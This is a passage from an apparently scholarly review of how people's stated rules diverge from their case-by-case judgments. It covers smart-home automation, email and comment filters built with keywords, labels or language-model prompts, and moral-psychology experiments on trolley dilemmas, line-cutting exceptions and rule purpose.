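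*AutoTap* (2019), by Zhang, He and colleagues, presents a system in which a person states a property the home should have, such as the heating never being on while a window is open. The software translates the property into linear temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must hold always, never or eventually, and then writes new rules or repairs old ones to satisfy it. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote trigger-action rules. This supports the view that many failures are errors of expression, since people could describe the outcome they wanted better than the triggers that would produce it.

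Stating the outcome is not always easy, though. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (2023) surveyed 447 people and asked them to write policies of this general kind for various scenarios. In some scenarios more than 90% wrote an appropriate policy, and in others nobody did. Participants also did not always object to the patterns that automated checking tools flag as undesirable, so a flagged rule may be what its author wanted.

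### Wishes that depend on circumstances

Palekar and colleagues examined whether eight commercial platforms prevented nine classes of error. As of January 2019, two platforms blocked rules that combined two events or two states, and no platform took active steps against any other class. Software can reject those combinations by logic alone, but it cannot detect from a rule's wording that the author left out a condition they would have wanted.

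In one example from Palekar and colleagues, a person writes the rule "If it is 11pm, turn off the porch light", stays out late and is unhappy to come home to a dark porch. The researchers treat this as a forgotten condition, "and I am home". The person may have had that condition in mind and left it out by mistake. But they may never have thought about late evenings out, and so had no complete wish to express. In that case, the rule suited the evenings they imagined but not this one, much like the calendar rule that shut out the spouse.

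Funk and colleagues describe many wishes of this sort. One of the researchers spent three years installing more than 150 connected devices at home. Even the living-room light had no single right setting. Someone walking through needs little light, guests talking need more, and someone reading needs a bright spotlight. Someone watching television wants dim, indirect light, while someone looking for lost keys wants as much light as possible. The rule "Turn on the light when someone enters" seems reasonable until the person who wrote it considers these cases one by one.

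A better rule language would cover some of these cases if the sensors could distinguish reading from watching television. The person writing the rules would still have to think of the cases, and the right behavior can differ between houses. In the researcher's first home, the dining room was next to the living room and already had enough light, so its lamp needed to come on only when people were eating. In the next home, the dining room was next to a different room, and the old rules were hard to carry over.

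Other failures from the same home were ordinary mistakes. One rule turned a light on when motion started and off when it stopped. A later rule turned it on when a door opened and off five minutes after the door closed. Each rule made sense on its own. But when someone came in, closed the door and kept moving around the room, the second rule turned the light off after five minutes, which presumably nobody in the house wanted.

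A person can also want an exception without wanting to change the rule. Funk and colleagues cite a field study by Alan and colleagues (2016), in which 30 British families used thermostats that balanced comfort against the price of energy. One design learned each family's preferred temperatures, and a family could temporarily override the learned setting. A separate "boost" button changed the temperature without affecting what the thermostat had learned, so a family could mark a day as unusual. A system that treats every manual correction as evidence of a faulty rule would lose that information. If someone turned up the heat because of a cold, it might keep the house too warm for weeks.

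### Disagreement within a household

According to Funk and colleagues, one knowledgeable person does the programming in most households, and everyone else lives with the results. They give the example of a husband who turns off the lights to save energy and a wife who feels safer with them on. If he writes the rule and she objects, neither has contradicted their own judgment, because the rule reflects only his.

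Disagreement between two people limits how well a shared rule can match their judgments, much as noise limits how well a rule can match one person's. Suppose that two partners each judge every evening whether the hall light should be on, and that they disagree on 20% of evenings. Any rule can satisfy only one of them on those evenings, so it can match at most 90% of their combined judgments (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5). Each partner might still be perfectly consistent. Asking each of them again would show this, but a log that didn't record who pressed the switch would look as if it came from one indecisive resident.

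Software that learns from manual corrections could easily misinterpret the log of a shared home. If one resident sets a rule that turns a light off and another switches it back on each time, the software may classify the rule as faulty and suggest deleting it, even though the first resident still wants it.

There is little direct evidence about these disagreements. *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs* (Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which four technology-savvy families received programmable devices for six weeks and attended workshops to help them find uses. The families struggled to think of anything they needed to automate, apart from social uses, which emerged in all four homes. Salovaara and colleagues argue that such systems should serve the people who use an automation as well as those who design it. They also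 cite a 19-day trial by Denefleh and colleagues (2019) in a shared student flat, where residents used sensor data to control one another and set rewards and penalties, among other things. Neither study measured how often residents disagreed about a particular action.

A rule's author may also care about the other person's wishes. The husband might approve of his rule in general but want the light left on when his wife is home alone. His own judgment about that case then conflicts with the rule he wrote. To find such conflicts, a researcher would have to ask him about evenings when she is there and evenings when she is not, and keep his answers separate from hers.

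## Email and comment filters

People usually write email and comment filters for themselves, so the household disagreements that complicate smart-home studies mostly don't arise. The filters are still difficult to write because they work on text. A person may want to see urgent mail first or remove hostile comments, but no fixed set of words makes a message urgent or a comment hostile.

### What people want from mail rules

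Park, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunities for Automating Email Processing*, surveyed 77 people about what they wanted their email to do automatically. They also examined 499 email scripts programmers had published on GitHub, and gave 12 programmers a tool for running short rules on their own inboxes for a week. Common mail programs could not express 47% of the needs in the survey, 91% of those in the scripts and 40% of the rules from the trial week.

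Many of the wishes depended on attributes that an email does not state, such as its priority, its deadline or whether it needs a reply. A simple rule has to infer these from something it can check, such as particular words. One participant's rule searched each message for the words "important" and "deadline", moved any match to a special folder and switched the inbox to a "concentration mode". A colleague's email saying "not important, read whenever" would trigger the rule, as would a shop's email about the deadline for a discount.

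Other wishes depended on circumstances. One respondent gave priority to research and colleagues for 30 to 40 hours a week and to a side project outside those hours. This person could judge the same email differently at noon and at 9 pm without being inconsistent. The 12 programmers created 24 modes, such as a research mode and a sleep mode, each with its own rules. One programmer had avoided ordinary mail filters because he could not switch them on for limited periods.

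A poor rule language was only part of the problem. Participants could have written about 60% of the trial week's rules in the mail programs they already had, but had not. Some found the menus cumbersome, and one had tried to mark a sender's mail as read with a filter that "didn't always work". Park and colleagues did not ask participants to judge the results message by message, so the study did not measure how often the rules agreed with participants' judgments.

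### Judging a rule by its counterexamples

People may also distrust a mail rule as soon as they read it. Pazzani (2000), in *Representation of Electronic Mail Filtering Profiles*, asked 133 computing students to act as a faculty member's assistant. Each student forwarded or discarded 40 messages, learning after every decision whether it was right. The students then rated how willing they would be to use each of nine filters for the same job, on a scale from −3 to +3. Software had produced all nine from the faculty member's mail.

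Three of the filters were lists of rules. One rule, for example, discarded any message that contained both "business" and "you". These three filters had average ratings close to zero. The students preferred filters that Pazzani calls prototypes, which compare a message with a list of words typical of unwanted mail and a list typical of wanted mail. The most popular prototype averaged 1.06. Pazzani also trained some filters on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong. The students rated the faulty prototype lower than the accurate one, but they did not prefer accurate rules to faulty ones.

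Pazzani's explanation is that people can easily imagine counterexamples to any rule. A rule that treats "XXX" as a sign of pornography also catches mail about Super Bowl XXX. The study did not test this explanation, and the learned rules may instead have looked arbitrary. But if it is right, the ease of finding a counterexample is a poor guide to how often a rule fails. The "XXX" rule might misfile one message a year. A prototype may misfile more, but few people could name one by looking at its two lists of words.

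### Sorting mail by written definitions

Language models let people describe a category of mail in a sentence instead of listing words. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) tested this on 231 emails from one person's inbox, giving several models a one-line definition of each message type, such as request, update or newsletter. Always guessing the most common type would have been right 57% of the time. The best model was right 74% of the time. A simple classifier trained on about 200 of the owner's labels reached 77% to 79%, but its lead over the best model was too small to be reliable.

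The inbox's existing labels, which came from keyword rules and an older model, were right only 28% of the time. Thirty-two emails counted as wrong because they had the label "client", which the owner had since dropped as a message type. Counting them all as correct would raise the score to only about 42%.

Lucca asked models to assign emails to the owner's projects, using a larger sample chosen to include difficult emails. One model was right 28% of the time when given only the projects' names and 68% of the time when the owner had added a line about each. Much of the original error therefore came from information the owner had left out.

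Two people relabelled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's answers. They agreed closely with the owner on message type (kappa of 0.81 and 0.86), but little more than chance would predict on whether an email needed a reply (0.15 and 0.05). The answer presumably depended on promises and relationships that the email did not mention. An assistant that has only the message and a definition would also lack that information.

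People also differ in how long they keep working on a filter. In *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026), participants created email features by describing them. One was satisfied with the first version of a filter for robotics events, while another came back on the second day because a deadline filter was showing inaccurate times.

### Three ways to build a comment filter

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could make a filter match their own judgments, and whether the match improved as they worked. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. They imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant labelled 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", marking 35 for removal on average, and then spent 15 minutes making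 a filter with each of three methods, in random order.

In the labelling method, participants labelled further comments and the software learned from their labels, choosing the comments it had classified with the least confidence for them to label next. In the rule method, they listed phrases that would cause a comment to be removed. A rule could also require a phrase from a second list or make an exception, and the software suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants. In the prompt method, participants described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wished, and the language model GPT-4 used each description to filter comments.

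The researchers scored each filter against the participant's 100 labels. Participants had already seen these comments, so someone who wrote a filter without seeing them first would probably do worse. The table shows the average differences between methods after 15 minutes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
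|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232* | 0.105* |
| Prompts minus labelling | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205* | 0.141* |
| Rules minus labelling | −0.004 | 0.097* | −0.027 | 0.036 |

Accuracy here is how often the filter's decision matched the participant's. Prompts caught many more unwanted comments than rules did, but they were no more accurate.

### How recall can rise without more agreement

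The table compares the keyword filter from the discussion of base rates with a hypothetical prompt-based filter whose recall is 23 points higher. Both filters sort the same 100 comments, 35 of which the person wants removed.

| | Keyword filter | Prompt-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted comments removed | 20 | 28 |
| Wanted comments removed (wrong blocks) | 10 | 18 |
| Unwanted comments left (wrong allows) | 15 | 7 |
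| Wanted comments left | 55 | 47 |
| Precision | 20/30 = 67% | 28/46 = 61% |
| Recall | 20/35 = 57% | 28/35 = 80% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

Both filters are ten points more accurate than doing nothing. The prompt-based filter removes eight more unwanted comments, but also eight more that the person wanted to keep. Something similar probably happened in the experiment. For a participant with 35 unwanted comments, the extra recall amounts to about eight more correct removals (0.232 × 35). Accuracy could stay level only if the filter also removed about eight more wanted comments. This calculation is rough because it treats averages over 37 people as if they described one person.

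Which filter is better depends on how bad a wrong allow is compared with a wrong block. If it is c times as bad, the weighted error total is 15c + 10 for the keyword filter and 7c + 18 for the prompt-based filter, so the prompt-based filter is better whenever c is above 1. Participants disagreed about which error was worse. One would rather read infuriating comments than end up in an echo chamber, while another thought seeing unwanted content was far worse than missing a post.

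The trained classifier had the highest accuracy on every field in Lucca's inbox, yet it would have ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task. One of the language models would have ignored only three, but 19 of the 24 tasks it would have created were unnecessary.

### Why precision stalled

On average, prompt-based filters reached 95% of their peak F1 score within about five minutes and 95% of their peak recall within seven. Keyword rules had lower recall, but it kept rising for the full 15 minutes. For both methods, precision levelled off or fell slightly.

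Wang and colleagues link this to participants' tendency to add new categories of unwanted comment and seldom narrow existing ones. Both systems removed a comment if it matched any one rule or prompt, so a new category could only increase the number of removals. Suppose the owner of the keyword filter adds a category that catches 12 more comments, eight of them unwanted. Recall rises from 57% to 80%, but precision stays at 67% (28 of 42), because the ten original wrong blocks remain and the new category adds four more. To correct the original ten, the owner would need a condition that spares them without also sparing many of the 20 comments the filter rightly removed.

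Some rules could have been much narrower. One participant's rule removed any comment that contained a political term, such as "Republicans" or "democrats", together with "kill", "dead" or "violence". Under a video about gun control, it would remove the comment "Democrats want to reduce gun violence".

Participants often found it harder to narrow a filter than to add categories to it. One wanted the model to distinguish threats from comments that merely used the words "shoot" or "kill". Another wanted it to tell minor insults from harmful attacks. They could see that the filter was wrong in a particular case but had trouble stating the difference in general terms.

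GPT-4 caused some of the errors itself. It removed the comment "Jessica is the best", which bewildered a participant whose prompt was about harmful descriptions. It also sometimes kept comments that participants had pasted into the prompt as examples of what to remove. A newer model should make fewer such mistakes, but it could still make errors where the prompt left out a distinction.

Some participants therefore borrowed from the other methods. They pasted misclassified comments into their prompts, or listed specific insults so that the model would not generalise too far.

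*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) tested a later tool meant to make refinement easier. Sixteen social-media users picked mistakes to fix or reviewed common kinds of mistake, and the software proposed edits to the prompt. Three rounds raised average recall from 0.51 to 0.60, while precision barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.717. The published F1 scores are too high to fit these averages, so the table may contain an error or the columns may cover different participants. Three rounds of fully automatic editing from the same starting prompt produced similar precision and recall.

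All 16 participants nevertheless preferred to guide the edits themselves. They may have fixed the mistakes that mattered most to them, which would not show up in a score that counts every mistake equally. They may also have overrated filters they had worked on, as the paper acknowledges.

### When each method felt easiest

Which method participants found easiest depended on what they knew about their own preferences. Those with a clear general aim, such as removing hate speech, found prompts easiest because they did not have to think of every relevant word. Keyword rules suited specific topics. One participant would list a few words to avoid news of a distressing event, such as a bombing.

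Labelling was easiest for participants who had intuitions about individual comments but could not state them as general rules. They also rated it less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other methods. Participants who already knew what they wanted found it tedious to make dozens of small decisions instead of stating it. One could not find enough comments calling for violence to label, and another worried that the software would learn the wrong rule if the unwanted comments all happened to mention Texas.

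Participants had no clear favourite when they ranked the methods for real use, even though prompts had higher recall. Some preferred rules because they could see exactly why a comment had disappeared. Prompts had another advantage for people who wanted to avoid abuse, because participants reviewed an average of 53 comments while writing them, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labelling.

A mismatch between a filter and the person who wrote it means different things depending on whether that person already held a general rule. Someone who knows only that certain comments bother them may have no rule in mind until they have to write one for the software. Their first prompt is a guess about how they would judge individual comments, and a comment the filter handles badly shows that the guess was wrong. Someone who has long believed that all insults should go, but wants to keep a particular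 insult, has a more serious conflict to resolve.

### Criteria that shift during grading

The comparison treats a participant's labels as fixed, but judging cases can change the standard a person applies. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine professional users of language models build automatic checks on a model's output. In the main task, the model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria for a good answer and graded some answers as good or bad, and the software selected checks that matched their grades.

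Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad answers they had not anticipated. Participants also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun and at first failed any answer that broke this rule, but after seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to reconsider what the rule about hashtags meant when the model wrote "Nike" for "#Nike". Several went back to change earlier grades.

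Shankar and colleagues describe how people need criteria to grade answers but work out those criteria by grading. They doubt that more time would end this circularity, because participants adapted their criteria to the particular answers they saw. A new model or prompt could therefore start the process again.

The study does not show how large the effect is. It reports no count of changed grades, sessions lasted little more than an hour at most, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied. People may have firmer criteria for their own mail. The participants who changed "all" to "most" may have realised that they had never needed every entity to be a proper noun, in which case the stricter rule misstated what they wanted, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage, in which case their preference had changed.

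Later work contains similar shifts. In Lucca's first round of labelling, "client" covered any exchange that might lead to a deal. The final definition covered only paying clients, and it described the sender instead of the message. One participant in the *Promptimizer* study switched some comments from "catch" to "not catch" while refining a filter. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) presents a tool in which people revise a comment-moderation prompt and expand a set of test examples together. Its experiment compared the tool with an ordinary prompt editor.

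### Labels made beforehand as a standard

If people change their criteria as they work, a filter may look wrong only because the labels are out of date. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' criteria may have changed as they saw more comments. Someone who became stricter while writing a prompt would add categories, and some of the new removals would count as errors under the old labels. This could explain part of the stalled precision.

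Changes in participants' criteria are unlikely to explain the difference between prompts and rules, because participants used the methods in random order and the researchers found no significant effect of order. If criteria had moved steadily away from the labels, filters built later should have scored worse, although practice could have hidden such a decline. Some errors were clearly the filter's, since the participant whose filter removed "Jessica is the best" still wanted to keep it.

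Inconsistent labels are a separate problem, and they limit recall more than precision when most comments should stay. Suppose each label matches the person's stable preference 90% of the time, and 35 of 100 comments are labeled "remove". Then about 31 comments are actually unwanted, since 0.9 × 31.25 + 0.1 × 68.75 = 35. A perfect filter would remove those 31, about 28 of which are labeled "remove", so its precision against the labels would be 90% but its recall only 80% (28 of 35). The actual match rate for Wang's participants is unknown because the study did not report a retest.

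Inconsistency can be hard to tell from a real change of standard. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement). The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could have been chance, and the relative importance of originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen call the changes drift, but random variation around stable priorities would produce much the same pattern.

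The same experiment shows the risk of fitting a system too closely to one set of judgments. The researchers tuned an idea-selection system to the first ratings and tested it in the second round. Its apparent improvement disappeared once they accounted for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed.

Labels made afterwards would have a different weakness, because the filter's decisions could influence them. Lucca's owner reviewed types that models had already proposed and, in the first round, kept 110 of 115. The proposals may have been right, or the owner may have accepted some they would not have chosen unprompted. Labels made before anyone builds a filter avoid this influence. Asking participants to relabel some comments at the end, without showing them the filter's decisions, would show how many of their judgments had changed.

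## Moral verdicts with unstated principles and exceptions

Some people who built comment filters knew that a comment should stay but could not say how it differed from the ones they wanted removed. Moral psychologists have studied the same difficulty with more closely matched cases. In their experiments, people judge by distinctions they cannot state and accept unwritten exceptions to familiar rules.

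### Trolley cases and double effect

For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected verdicts through a public website between September 2003 and January 2004. About 5,000 visitors from 120 countries, but mostly from English-speaking ones, judged the cases described here. Each visitor read three moral dilemmas and a control question with an obvious answer, such as whether a doctor with an unlimited supply of a drug may give it to a dying patient.

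In one dilemma, Denise is on a runaway train heading for five people. She can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, Frank is on a footbridge and can stop a runaway train only by shoving a large man into its path. Of the people who saw Denise's case first, 89% said she may turn the train, but only 11% of those who saw Frank's case first said he may shove the man.

This pattern fits the principle of double effect, which holds that causing harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of achieving a greater good, but not as the means of achieving it. Denise's plan would work even if the side track were empty, whereas Frank's depends on using the man's body. But Frank also touches his victim, and he creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one.

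The researchers therefore wrote a more closely matched pair of scenarios. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends a train onto a side track, where a heavy object will slow it down and give five men time to escape. In Ned's case the heavy object is a man. In Oscar's case a man is standing in front of the object and will die, but the train would slow down without him. Of the people asked, 56% found Ned's action acceptable and 72% found Oscar's acceptable. This 16-point gap is much smaller than the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank, so double effect probably explains only part of the first result. Both gaps were in the same direction in every demographic group large enough to test.

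### Verdicts without justifications

Hauser and colleagues then examined explanations from 597 people who had judged Denise's action permissible but not Frank's. They set a low standard, accepting any answer that gave a factual difference between the cases as the reason. They excluded 267 answers that were blank or added an assumption to the story, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. Of the other 330 answers, 70% did not meet the standard. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others said that Denise's action was acceptable because it saved more lives and that Frank's was wrong because killing is wrong, without explaining why saving more lives did not also excuse Frank.

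The 70% figure depends on how the excluded answers are counted. Failures make up only 39% of the 597 if everyone who gave those answers had a real reason, and 83% if none of them did. Of the people who had read moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of the rest.

The Ned and Oscar cases were harder to study, because only 5.8% of people who judged both in one session gave different verdicts. The stories probably looked too similar. The researchers therefore asked people who had judged only one case to judge the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's action permissible but not Ned's. Only 23 of their explanations were clear enough to use, and three of those were sufficient.

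Some of the 68 may have answered inconsistently after 20 weeks and so had no principle to state, but this probably explains only a minority of them. The original verdicts imply that at least 16% of people would permit Oscar's action and forbid Ned's. The researchers wrote only to people whose first verdict fitted this pattern, which raises the expected share to about 28% if equal numbers had started with each case. The observed share was 33%.

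### Principles that people can name but reject

People can state some principles much more easily than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three: that harming by action is worse than harming by omission, that harming through physical contact is worse than harming without it, and that harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. They wrote 18 pairs of cases that differed in only one of these respects. In one pair, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge, while Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off it.

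The 332 participants rated each action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). Average ratings followed the relevant principle in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Participants then explained their ratings for up to five pairs in which they had followed the principle. The table groups these explanations, each of which could fall into more than one row.

| Explanation | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
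|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a difference that fitted their ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit their ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Said they were unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Reported a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most participants could name the contact principle, but some then rejected it. One wrote that pulling the lever had seemed more passive than pushing the man, but "that view is hard to justify now". A principle can therefore predict a person's verdicts even if the person doesn't accept it.

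Cushman and colleagues suspect that participants invented many of the reported mistakes because they had no better explanation. Some of the mistakes may have been real. In five of the six pairs about means and side effects, average ratings differed by half a point or less. With so small a difference, a larger share of the people who followed the principle would have done so by chance, and they would have had nothing to justify. When the researchers accounted for the size of the difference, participants' explanations still differed across the three principles, but with only 18 pairs, this check is rough.

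People may also reach verdicts that fit double effect without holding it as a moral principle, even unconsciously. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects also affects how people understand events in nonmoral terms, and that its effect on moral judgment seems to depend on this. Someone might, for instance, see Ned as intending the man's death more fully than Oscar does, and apply only the familiar idea that intended harm is worse. That person couldn't be expected to state the principle of double effect, because they didn't use it to reach their verdict.

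### When people accept cutting in line

Everyday rules raise a different problem, because people can state the rule but not its exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked online participants whether various people may skip the line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. They analysed answers from 301 people about 25 cases. The table shows the approximate shares who said yes in some of these cases, calculated from percentages in the paper's appendix. The appendix does not label those percentages, but comparing them with the paper's chart of verdicts shows that they are the shares who said no.

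| Place | Person who wants to go first | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | Wants to order a sandwich | 21% |
| Deli | Has questions about a catering order for next week | 31% |
| Deli | Is eating there and wants a refill of tap water | 56% |
| Deli | Dropped a spoon and needs another | 85% |
| Deli | Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Bathroom | Needs to use the bathroom | 25% |
| Bathroom | Is about to throw up | 86% |
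| Airport | Has a flight in three hours | 19% |
| Airport | Has a flight in 20 minutes | 59% |

A flat ban on cutting in line would have matched about 79% of verdicts in the sandwich case but only 11% in the diabetic customer case. Participants did not state a rule first, so these figures don't show how often their verdicts matched their own rules.

The participants' judgments do not all fit a simple exception that lets people cut if they do not want the main service, which at the deli means buying something. That exception explains why cutting was acceptable for the person who wanted a spoon. But most participants also accepted cutting by the diabetic customer, who wanted to buy something, and rejected it by the customer with questions about catering, who did not.

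Awad and colleagues take the intermediate percentages as a sign that people do not apply a simple rule. But if 56% of people accept the water refill, each person may still have a sharp rule, with different people drawing the line in different places.

The paper's explanation is that people apply a familiar rule quickly but can override it by thinking more slowly, either about the consequences or about what everyone could agree to. As a test of this, participants also rated how each act would affect the people in line and the person cutting, and how things would go if everyone in that situation cut. This last rating had the strongest correlation with their verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting seemed to have no influence, which is surprising given the diabetic customer. But the analysis compared people who had judged the same case, and found that those who saw a larger benefit were no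 more lenient. Need could still matter to the difference between needing sugar and wanting a sandwich.

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a larger set of cases, which 403 people judged. The cases varied the length of the delay, how badly off the person would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting would defeat the purpose of the line. In one case, the person had already waited and received an apple, but it was rotten, so they hadn't gotten what the line was for.

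### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Psychologists use the term universalization for asking "What if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) proposed that people use it, alongside rules and harm, to decide whether an action is wrong. Their participants read what would happen to a village's fish depending on how many people used a new fishing hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people work out such consequences for themselves.

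Participants watched clips from a video game in which eight characters line up to collect water and one leaves the line to reach it sooner. There were 39 maps, with different obstacles and water sources. About 40 people judged whether leaving was morally acceptable. The researchers also simulated each map with every character heading straight for the water, and measured the result as

gain = (total time if all stay in line − total time in the situation tested) ÷ last character's time if all stay in line.

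Suppose four characters who stay in line finish after 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps, for a total of 100. If the last one leaves the line, finishes after 15 steps and delays one other by two steps, the total falls to 77 and the gain is 23/40, or about 0.58. If all four rush into a narrow path and block one another, the total might rise to 160, for a gain of −1.5. Counting only the actual outcome favours the one who left, but universalization does not, because it considers what would happen if everyone did the same.

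On one map, participants rejected a character's move into a narrow path ahead of the others, even though it saved time overall and did little harm. It would have gone badly if everyone had tried it. Across all the maps, a model that combined universalization with four measures of the actual outcome explained about 79% of the variation in average verdicts, compared with 70% without universalization. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same maps.

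Every participant accepted leaving the line on at least some maps. When Kwon and colleagues analysed each person separately, universalization helped predict the verdicts of 64% of participants, so the others may find exceptions in some other way.

Nobody could fully simulate a world without lines, since what each person does would depend on what everyone else does. *How do People Universalize?* compares models of the shortcuts people might use instead. *How universal is universalization?* notes that the earlier evidence comes only from English-speaking residents of the United States.

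### Letter and purpose

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the wording alone settled most cases. Fuller asked whether the rule would exclude a working military truck that citizens wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He argued that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose.

Four experiments in Portuguese, mostly with Brazilian volunteers, tested how people treat such cases. In the first, based on Schauer's restaurant example, participants read that the owner had banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance after one ran around barking. Nearly all (97%) said that another badly behaved dog would break the rule, 48% said that a guide dog would, and 7% said that a goldfish would.

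The second experiment used rules about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. About 62% of answers called an act a violation when it broke only the rule's wording, such as wearing brand-new shoes indoors, compared with about 22% when it broke only the rule's purpose, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. Wording therefore affected judgments more than purpose did, though both mattered.

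But this result depended on whether people were also asked to rate moral blame. In the last experiment, 364 people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether someone had broken a rule. Those who were not asked about blame gave similar ratings to violations of the rule's wording (3.46 on average) and violations of its purpose (3.54). Among those who also rated blame, the averages were 4.58 for wording and 3.45 for purpose.

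There are two plausible explanations. People may think that a rule's wording and purpose both matter, but focus on the wording when a separate question asks about blame. Or they may think that only the wording matters, but hesitate to say "she broke the rule" about someone who did nothing wrong. A separate question about blame lets them say that the person is blameless and still acknowledge the violation. *Excuse Validation*, a cross-cultural study, examines this reluctance to call a blameless act a violation.

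All these answers concern whether someone broke a rule, whereas the line-cutting studies asked whether the act was acceptable. A person can say that the guide dog breaks the rule and still want it admitted, so the 48% would not necessarily turn it away. Participants also read the purpose in the story, while an assistant given only an instruction usually has to infer it.

### An incomplete rule or a contradiction

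Suppose someone says "cutting in line is wrong" and then lets the diabetic customer go first. They contradict themselves only if they meant that cutting is wrong whatever the reason. Few people are likely to mean that, since everyone in the video-game study accepted some departures from the order of the line. The person stated their view incompletely. Adding "unless someone urgently needs help" would complete it without changing the verdict or what they believed when they spoke.

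If the person insists that the rule has no exceptions but still lets the customer through, the rule and the verdict really do conflict. The person can resolve the conflict only by changing one of them, as people sometimes do when they meet a counterexample.

In the trolley studies, people who could not explain their verdicts had not stated a rule that those verdicts could contradict. Others cited both the number of lives and the wrongness of killing. These two principles conflict if neither has limits, but the participants may have had limits in mind that they could not express. Those who rejected the contact principle had a more serious problem, because they had judged one act worse than another based on a factor they considered irrelevant.

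An agreement rate counts turning away the diabetic customer as one wrong block, whether the person left an exception unstated or holds conflicting views. Asking afterwards whether they meant the rule to cover the case may not reveal which it was, because by then they know which answer would make them look consistent.

### Telling an exception from an excuse

A sceptic can reply that people often make up exceptions after the fact to protect a verdict they have already reached. With enough exceptions, any set of verdicts can fit any rule. Between 6% and 16% of the explanations in the table relied on a principle that did not fit the person's own ratings, which gives this reply some support.

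How well someone explains an exception is a poor test of whether a principle guided it. Many people in the trolley studies followed a consistent pattern without being able to state it, and an articulate person can explain a verdict with a reason that played no part in it. Hauser and colleagues similarly point out that people who pick the right principle from a list might only be choosing one that matches their verdict.

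New cases provide better evidence of whether a stated exception is the real reason for a verdict. Suppose a man lets a friend cut in ahead of him and says it's because she only has a quick question. If he cares about the delay, he should also accept a stranger with a quick question and refuse a friend with a long order. If he does the opposite, the quick question was an excuse for favouring a friend. The test is stronger if he states the exception before he sees the new cases, because then he can't adjust it to fit them.

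Changing who benefits also helps test whether an exception is sincere. Someone who thinks a flight in 20 minutes justifies cutting in line should accept it when they are the one who has to wait. Participants in the line-cutting studies judged strangers and had nothing to gain from excusing them, so their exceptions are probably sincere. But the studies cannot show how people treat exceptions that favour themselves.

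A real exception should also reappear when the person is asked again. None of the trolley or line-cutting experiments tested whether people gave the same answers a second time, so some of the recorded exceptions may have been slips.

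## Moral principles confronted with counterexamples

When people notice that a moral principle they endorse conflicts with their verdict on a case, they give up the principle more often than the verdict. This finding comes from experiments that let participants choose between the two, which the trolley and line-cutting studies did not do. The preference for verdicts may not mean that they are more trustworthy, because they depend partly on the order in which people see the cases. The principles people endorse afterwards can also depend on that order.

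### Reflective equilibrium

These experiments imitate a method that many philosophers use. In 1954 Nelson Goodman wrote that we amend a rule of reasoning if it leads to a conclusion we are unwilling to accept, and reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the same idea to ethics. He called the goal reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting both principles and judgments about cases until they no longer conflict.

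Suppose someone believes that people should always keep their promises. They imagine a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a road accident on the way. They think she should stop and help, so they add an exception for emergencies to the principle. Then they remember promising to help a cousin move house and going to a concert instead, which seemed fine at the time. They can't think of an exception covering the concert that they would also grant to other people, so they leave the principle as it is and decide they were wrong to go.

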